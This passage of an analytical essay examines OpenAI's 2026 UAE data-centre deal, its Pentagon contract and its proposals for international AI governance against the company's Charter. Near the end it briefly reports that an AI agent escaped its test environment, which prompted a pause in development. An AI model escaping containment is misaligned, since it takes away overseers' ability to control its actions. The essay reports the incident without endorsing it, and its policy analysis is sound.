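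War has complicated the project. In 2026 Iran attacked Gulf states that host American forces, damaging two Amazon data centres in the UAE. In April its armed forces released a video naming Stargate UAE as a possible target. Officials now plan to spread the later phases across the country, and are considering underground halls and air defences. The first 200 megawatts were due in 2026 but were still not online in late October, according to EconoTimes' *G42 Chief Says UAE Aims to Export AI Services*.

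The project fairly clearly fails the first part of OpenAI's definition of democratic AI, which is a free market and fair competition. Several American companies are taking part, but a member of the ruling family controls the local partner, and the two governments agreed to shut Chinese suppliers out.

The second part is people's freedom to direct AI as they choose. OpenAI can give Emiratis a capable chatbot, but it can't protect them from laws that punish criticism of the state. A user in the UAE is probably as free as one in Texas to plan a holiday or learn chemistry with ChatGPT, but not to draft a pamphlet against the government.

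The last part of the definition bars governments from using AI to amass control. Oracle's chairman, Larry Ellison, has said that the finished cluster could connect every Emirati government agency to the most advanced models. A ministry could use those models to issue permits faster or to read everyone's messages. There is no public evidence that the government has used OpenAI's models for repression. But whether the UAE meets the definition depends on how its government uses AI, and Emiratis have no independent parliament or press to find out how their security services use it. OpenAI's *Strengthening democratic oversight in national security* (August 2026) offered tools and training to democratic oversight bodies, but the UAE has no such body with real power over its rulers.

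The Charter gives a more mixed result. When OpenAI announced Stargate UAE, it said the site could supply computing power within 2,000 miles, an area that holds up to half the world's population. That area includes much of South Asia and East Africa, where more computing power could help many people who need it. But the Charter also commits OpenAI to avoid enabling uses of AI that "unduly concentrate power", and OpenAI's local partner answers to the national security chief of a hereditary government.

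OpenAI generally defends its foreign deals by arguing that countries which can't get American AI will turn to an authoritarian version. The argument has force here because the UAE had AI ties with China and agreed to cut them. OpenAI can also argue that it decides who has access to its models and reviews the risks before each deployment, and that it could do neither with a Chinese open-weight model.

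The critics' best answer is that a new supplier doesn't make a government more democratic. An Emirati official with an American model has at least as much power over citizens as one with a Chinese model. The conditions that Reuters reported cover China, chips and investment, but not elections, courts or free speech. The US government gets an ally from the deal and the Emirati government gets computing power, but neither has promised Emiratis anything about their rights.

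OpenAI also has a conflict of interest in the UAE, because its safeguards there depend on its willingness to refuse a customer that may soon be funding its data centres in several ways. According to *OpenAI expands Abu Dhabi partnerships across energy, government, investment* (Lee, 2026), OpenAI signed further agreements in Abu Dhabi on energy, investment and public services in November 2026, while funds from the region were reportedly discussing a share in a financing round of $20 billion to $30 billion.

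The deal is defensible as a way to keep the UAE from aligning with China, but much harder to defend as democratic AI, because it meets the definition only if one trusts the Emirati government to restrain itself.

### The Pentagon agreement

OpenAI's definition also applies to the US government, and the company's work for the Pentagon became the main test of that definition. On 27 February 2026, hours after talks between Anthropic and the Pentagon collapsed, Altman announced a deal to deploy OpenAI's models on classified networks. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) lists three red lines, which bar the use of its technology for mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons and high-stakes automated decisions, such as social credit scores.

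OpenAI's Pentagon contract allowed "all lawful purposes". It barred "unconstrained monitoring" of Americans' private information, but tied that limit to existing law, which critics said permits a lot of surveillance. The Defense Intelligence Agency told Congress in 2021 that it bought bulk smartphone location data and didn't believe it needed a warrant, according to Transformer's *OpenAI's Pentagon red lines are a mirage*. Anthropic had wanted a binding promise that the Pentagon wouldn't use its models on such commercial data, and its talks with the Pentagon broke down largely over this. Katrina Mulligan, OpenAI's head of national security partnerships, conceded that the company "can't protect against a government agency buying commercially available data sets".

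On 2 March OpenAI and the Pentagon amended the text. The new clause bars intentional domestic surveillance of "U.S. persons and nationals" and explicitly covers commercially acquired data. The Pentagon also affirmed that its intelligence agencies, such as the NSA, would need a separate agreement. This answers the critics' most specific objection. The words "intentionally" and "deliberate" still leave some room for surveillance, because an agency could gather Americans' data during another task and say it had not set out to.

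Enforcement is the larger problem. The Pentagon can reach the models only through the cloud, where OpenAI runs its own safety filters, and OpenAI staff with security clearances work alongside the users. OpenAI is therefore more likely to notice abuse than a company that hands over a model and has no further involvement. If the Pentagon broke the terms, OpenAI could end the contract. But outsiders have seen only the passages of the contract that OpenAI chose to publish, and The Intercept (2026) told readers not to expect proof. Jessica Tillipman, a procurement law expert quoted by Transformer, asked which provision would take precedence if a safety filter blocked a lawful use.

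In September, Biddle (2026), in *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No*, published contract documents in which the Pentagon sought models with "minimal refusal rates". OpenAI replied that the text was an early draft and that it had rejected the clause. A government lawyer confirmed that the document was the signed version, then withdrew the confirmation hours later. A related document that OpenAI did sign dates from 6 February, three weeks before Altman's announcement, so even if Biddle is right about the clause, the clause may not be part of the later deal.

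Almost all of this dispute concerned Americans, who make up about 4 per cent of the world's population. The surveillance clause doesn't protect a Kenyan or a Brazilian whose data the Pentagon wants to analyse. Governments do spy abroad, and some of that spying prevents attacks, so a blanket ban on it would be unrealistic. Still, the Charter's ban on uses that harm humanity or unduly concentrate power has no exception for foreigners.

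### Reach and exclusion

OpenAI's best evidence that it serves humanity is its ordinary product, ChatGPT, which most people can use without paying. In September 2026 the company reported 1.2 billion weekly users, about one person in seven. OpenAI for Countries has had little to do with this. Osborne reports that people in Vietnam and Pakistan, which are not rich countries, use advanced features such as data analysis and coding agents more than twice as much per person as others do. But these figures come from the 70 or so countries with the most ChatGPT use, so they leave out the places where hardly anyone has it.

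A weekly user may also get very little. Osborne says a typical "power user" uses about seven times as much of the models' advanced reasoning as a typical user. Malta's deal is valuable because the paid version is better than the free one, and most governments have not bought the paid version for their citizens.

Other people can't use the service at all. OpenAI has long left mainland China, Russia, Iran and North Korea off its list of supported countries, which together have about 1.7 billion people, a fifth of humanity. Governments are partly responsible, since Beijing blocks ChatGPT and American sanctions restrict business with Iran and North Korea. In August 2025 OpenAI also released two open-weight models, which people in these countries can run without the company's permission, and Chinese users have capable models from their own companies.

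But OpenAI has not treated the exclusion as a shortfall it intends to correct. Lehane's proposal would have made the exclusion official policy, and ordinary people in the excluded countries could not have ended it, because only their governments could move to another tier.

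## Can a race with authoritarian states be squared with the Charter's promise to cooperate?

In its 2018 Charter, OpenAI was more concerned with preventing a race to build AGI than with winning one. It warned that the last stage of development might become "a competitive race without time for adequate safety precautions", so it promised to stop competing with, and start assisting, any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building AGI first. It also promised to help create "a global community working together to address AGI's global challenges".

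OpenAI left the details of the first promise to case-by-case agreements, but suggested that a typical trigger might be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years". The reasoning is that two laboratories close to AGI are both under pressure to skip safety tests, because testing takes time. If one drops out, the other is freed from that pressure and gains extra staff and computing power. This works best when only two laboratories are in front, since a third would keep up the pressure.

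### Could OpenAI ever stop for a Chinese project?

As worded, the Charter's promise covers any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project", whatever its nationality. But OpenAI never defined "value-aligned". A Chinese laboratory might qualify if the term means committed to safe AGI that benefits everyone, but almost certainly wouldn't if it means committed to OpenAI's later democratic principles, because Lehane regards even DeepSeek as state-controlled.

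The Charter names no outside judge, so OpenAI would decide for itself whether a rival had the right values and was close enough to AGI. It would have a strong commercial reason to decide that the rival failed at least one of these tests.

The law would also make it hard for OpenAI to assist a Chinese project. The US government, which ordered Anthropic to keep foreigners away from its best models, would be very unlikely to let OpenAI give its technology to a laboratory in Beijing. OpenAI could still stop competing without assisting, since no law requires it to race. But it believes that an authoritarian government would use AGI to entrench its power, and given that belief, standing aside for a project under Beijing's control would be reckless. OpenAI therefore has a respectable reason to refuse, so the promise offers the least protection in a race with authoritarian states, which the company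 talks about more than any other.

Anthropic is a more likely candidate, since former OpenAI employees founded it with safety as their main concern. But Altman now describes the gap between the two companies as large, and there is no public sign that OpenAI would stop competing with Anthropic either.

The promise may also have expired. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, Brockman declared "Welcome to the AGI era", according to Fortune's *Sam Altman on the burden of leading OpenAI amid AI safety concerns* (2026). If he was right, no rival can now come close to AGI before OpenAI does, and the Charter has no equivalent promise about superintelligence. Altman told Fortune that people define AGI in very different ways and that arguing over the exact threshold can distract from the risks. That is sensible, but without a threshold OpenAI can't determine whether the promise still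 applies.

### The "zero-sum race" and the op-ed's fourth step

In January 2025 Lehane told Fox News that the United States was building democratic AI while "the other" country would build authoritarian AI. "And this is really like a zero-sum race," he said. In a zero-sum contest, one side's gain is the other's loss, so the two have no reason to cooperate.

That is a poor description of AI safety, because an AI system that escaped human control could hurt both Americans and Chinese people. Lehane was probably speaking loosely. He was promoting the Economic Blueprint, in which OpenAI also asked for an international coalition to develop shared safety standards. But a coalition of friendly countries is much narrower than the global community in the Charter.

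Altman had been more conciliatory six months earlier. The fourth step in his 2024 op-ed was to find new ways for the world to agree on norms for AI, with a role for the global south, and he wrote that this would require a continuing dialogue with China. He offered several models:

- the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civilian nuclear sites;
- a network of national AI safety institutes, with an investment fund for countries that follow democratic AI rules;
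- ICANN, the organisation that coordinates internet names and addresses.

ICANN is the most interesting of these for the all-humanity pledge because the US government, which set it up in 1998, gave up its last formal oversight in 2016. The US could also give up control of an AI body it led, but Altman didn't propose a date or a condition for doing so.

Altman had paired competition with cooperation from the start, though not equally. In the first three steps he asked Washington for specific things, such as data centres and export rules, while the fourth, on cooperation, was a list of possibilities. The fourth step was also a retreat from OpenAI's 2023 post *Governance of superintelligence*, in which the company wanted people everywhere to set the "bounds and defaults" of AI systems democratically. OpenAI admitted then that it didn't know how to design a mechanism for this.

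### The proposals of 2026

OpenAI became more specific on 13 May 2026. Hours before President Trump met China's president, Xi Jinping, Lehane told reporters that the United States could use its lead in AI to build a global governance body. He compared it to the IAEA, of which China is a member, and said that AI "transcends" ordinary trade disputes. He suggested that one way to start was to connect the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a government office that tests AI models, with similar institutes abroad, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI Floats Idea of Global AI Governance Body With US, China* (2026).

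Altman and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, went further on 8 June in *Built for broad benefit* (2026), calling for an international organisation to coordinate the leading AI projects and reduce the risk of catastrophe. It should let the world act together, "including slowing frontier development when needed". They thought this necessary because the incentives of commercial and national competition "are hard to escape". This extends the Charter's worry about a late-stage race to competition between countries.

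In the Financial Times on 1 July, Altman proposed a "US-led international forum". Government representatives and independent experts would set standards, analyse risks and guard against commercial pressure to race unsafely. The forum would also make AI "available to nations and companies that participate and follow the rules", as quoted in SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman calls for US-led international forum to set global AI standards* (2026).

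OpenAI added some technical detail on 21 September in *Building standards for the next phase of AI*. The company was particularly concerned about recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do a growing share of the work of developing their successors. It wanted common ways to measure how much research inside an AI company is automated, to decide when a person must step in, and to classify and report accidents. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants the US to lead global AI standards*, quotes OpenAI's assurance that the standards "would not be licenses, mandatory prerelease review, or approval requirements".

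Then, on 30 November, Altman and Brockman asked AI laboratories to agree on limits to how far superintelligence may exceed human abilities. The limits could loosen as safety methods improved and people became more capable, but a laboratory would have to show it had enough safeguards before passing each threshold. They wrote that they "would rather never build superintelligence" than surrender humanity's control over its future, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*.

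| Proposal | Leader | Possible members | Power over members |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lehane, May | United States | Countries around the world, potentially including China | Safety standards, on the IAEA's model |
| Altman and Pachocki, June | Not specified | The leading AI projects | Coordinated action, including a slowdown |
| Altman, July | United States | Nations and companies that follow the rules | Access to the technology for those that comply |
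| OpenAI, September | United States, through CAISI | A network of safety institutes as the starting point | None; each government decides whether to adopt the standards |
| Altman and Brockman, November | Not specified | AI laboratories | Limits on capability, with no inspector or penalty named |

Altman's July forum would have more generous terms of entry than Lehane's tiers of March 2025, which ruled China out. The forum would judge members by whether they followed the rules, so China could in principle join and get access. This is much closer to the Charter, though people whose governments refused to join would still go without access.

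China's place is also less secure than Lehane's remark in May implies. In September, OpenAI proposed building on the safety institutes in Australia, Canada, Germany, France, Kenya, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, India and the UK. China isn't on that list, although OpenAI said that the standards should not favour any country. In another policy post, *Keeping America out in front on AI*, OpenAI hoped that American standards would become "a model for democracies around the world", which is a narrower audience than the whole world.

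Most of the proposals are weak on enforcement. An inspector can count centrifuges in a nuclear plant, but companies train their models inside data centres that outsiders can barely see into, as SiliconANGLE noted. The November proposal partly addresses this by measuring progress by perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text. Lower scores are better, and a score of ten means that the model's predictions of the next word are, on average, as uncertain as a choice among ten equally likely words.

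Rivals could use a shared score to agree on limits without revealing how they build their models. But they would all have to use the same test, on text that was not in any model's training data, and someone would have to check that each laboratory had submitted its best model. As Constantin pointed out, Altman and Brockman didn't suggest who should do this checking or where the first limit should be.

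### Altman's dispute with Anthropic

While making these proposals, Altman kept up the op-ed's case for democratic AI, and he was making it again in July 2026. *Sam Altman renews his 'democratic AI' pitch* (Stan, 2026) covers this alongside a disagreement with Anthropic, whose chief executive, Dario Amodei, wanted tighter export controls on chips.

Altman warns of authoritarian AI but has become sceptical of tighter controls on AI chips. In an October interview with Politico, he said that current controls treat the chips like the centrifuges that enrich uranium, although a company can train a model in one country and send its weights to another over a cable. In Huxiu's *Sam Altman专访* (2026), a condensed Chinese version of the interview, he also rejects the "zero-sum" idea that only Americans should enjoy AI's benefits. Lehane had used the term "zero-sum" approvingly 21 months earlier.

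Altman's point about weights is correct, since a Chinese company could get around chip controls by training a model on chips in another country and bringing the weights home. But this doesn't show that the controls are useless, because the company would still need a great many chips to train the model and more to run it for millions of users. Altman also has a commercial interest in looser rules, because OpenAI for Countries depends on shipping American chips abroad. The tighter controls Anthropic supports have a drawback for humanity too, because they could slow the growth of computing power in countries that pose no threat.

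In the same interview, Altman said he wanted the United States to have the most powerful models, the most computing power and the soundest rules, but didn't want only Americans to benefit. He warned that people could lose control of AI, but thought it would be just as disastrous if excessive restrictions in the name of safety left it in the hands of a few companies or even a single superpower. His concern about concentrated power is hard to reconcile with his wish for American supremacy unless the United States leads by a modest margin and shares what it has.

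Altman also disagreed with Anthropic about how strictly governments should regulate AI (Stanciuc, 2026, *Sam Altman tells Politico the world "should accept some harm from AI"*). He said that society should accept some limited harm in return for AI's benefits and people's freedom to use it, but never the risk of a catastrophe. He therefore supported limits on the most advanced models and opposed licences for those a generation or two behind. This distinction helps with international rules, because a treaty covering only a few frontier models is easier to negotiate than one covering all models.

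### Resistance in Washington, and a rival body in Shanghai

A US-led body needs a US government willing to lead it. White House officials indicated before May that they would reject worldwide governance of AI, Claims Journal reported. On 22 September, the day before Altman addressed the UN Security Council, Trump told the General Assembly that the United States "rejects" worldwide regulation of AI. He said the country was far ahead of China and everyone else and would stay ahead, according to ABC News' *OpenAI, Anthropic CEOs at UN call for global cooperation on AI* (2026).

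Trump's administration is more willing to talk to China directly. That same month, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Chinese vice premier He Lifeng discussed a system for warning each other when an AI accident threatened national security. Curi (2026), in *Ahead of Sam Altman's UN address, OpenAI proposes new ways to track*, expected industry recommendations to heavily shape the American approach. OpenAI's common scale for classifying accidents could therefore be useful, because the two governments can't reliably warn each other about serious accidents if they disagree about what counts as serious.

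Chinese Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization in 2025, and 29 countries signed an agreement to establish it in July 2026, with a headquarters planned for Shanghai. The United States has its own grouping, Pax Silica, which aims to secure supplies of chips and minerals and had 24 signatories after its June summit. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) describes both, along with a UN dialogue in Geneva that all 193 member states could attend. The United States sent a senior adviser and took part only at working level.

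The Chinese organisation weakens Altman's July offer. Tanner and colleagues report that in the consultations before Geneva, governments' first priority was building their own AI capacity, while most other groups put safety first. Altman's forum would suit these governments because it would give them technology in return for following safety rules. But a country that can download Chinese models for free and have a seat in Shanghai has less reason to accept rules written under American leadership. It is also doubtful that Beijing would trust Washington to write them, a question that *OpenAI Calls for US to Lead Global AI Standards* (2026) raises.

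### Does talk of a race make cooperation harder?

Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the University of Cambridge warned in a 2018 paper, *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage*, that describing AI as a race can itself make conflict more likely and encourage developers to cut corners on safety.

A race could make cooperation harder in several ways. If American and Chinese leaders both believe that the winner will dominate the world, neither will readily accept months of extra testing. Each will also suspect that the other's proposal for limits is a trick to catch up. A politician who has told voters that a Chinese lead would be a disaster will struggle to persuade them to accept an agreement that slows American companies down.

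Trump's speech fits this account, since he treated the American lead as something to protect from global rules. But it is weak evidence that OpenAI's language did any harm. Trump would very likely have opposed international regulation even if Lehane had never given an interview, and the rivalry with China is much older than ChatGPT. Bessent and He were also able to discuss accidents during the supposed race.

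OpenAI's behaviour is mixed evidence too. Altman told the Security Council that OpenAI was not "locked in a race" that prevented it from slowing down, and the company says it paused work on its strongest models in September after an agent escaped its test environment. Yet Altman and Brockman said the pause came "at a real competitive cost", and they want shared rules so that careful laboratories don't fall behind. ABC News noted that OpenAI and Anthropic both released new models in the week after they called for a slower pace.

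Lehane replies to the critics that a lead gives the United States leverage. He says countries that want American chips and models will accept safety conditions to get them, and a country that is well ahead can pause without falling behind. The leverage is considerable, since the United States has about 75 per cent of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers and China about 15 per cent, according to a UN scientific panel cited by Tanner and colleagues.

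This reply is convincing for countries that have to buy their AI from others, but less so for China, which makes its own models and whose cooperation matters most. The nuclear precedent has the same weakness. Altman is right that the IAEA began work in 1957, while the United States and the Soviet Union were building up their arsenals, but its inspections have mainly constrained countries without nuclear weapons. The superpowers first agreed to limit their own arsenals in 1972, when the Soviet Union had roughly caught up. This is only one case, but it suggests that rivals may bargain more seriously when neither is far ahead.

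Competition and cooperation are compatible up to a point. The United States and China could share accident reports and safety standards while their companies competed just as hard, which would go some way towards the global community the Charter describes. But a slowdown would mostly restrain whoever was ahead, so Altman and Pachocki's organisation would hold back American companies first, including OpenAI. Neither man says whether those companies should comply if China refused to join.
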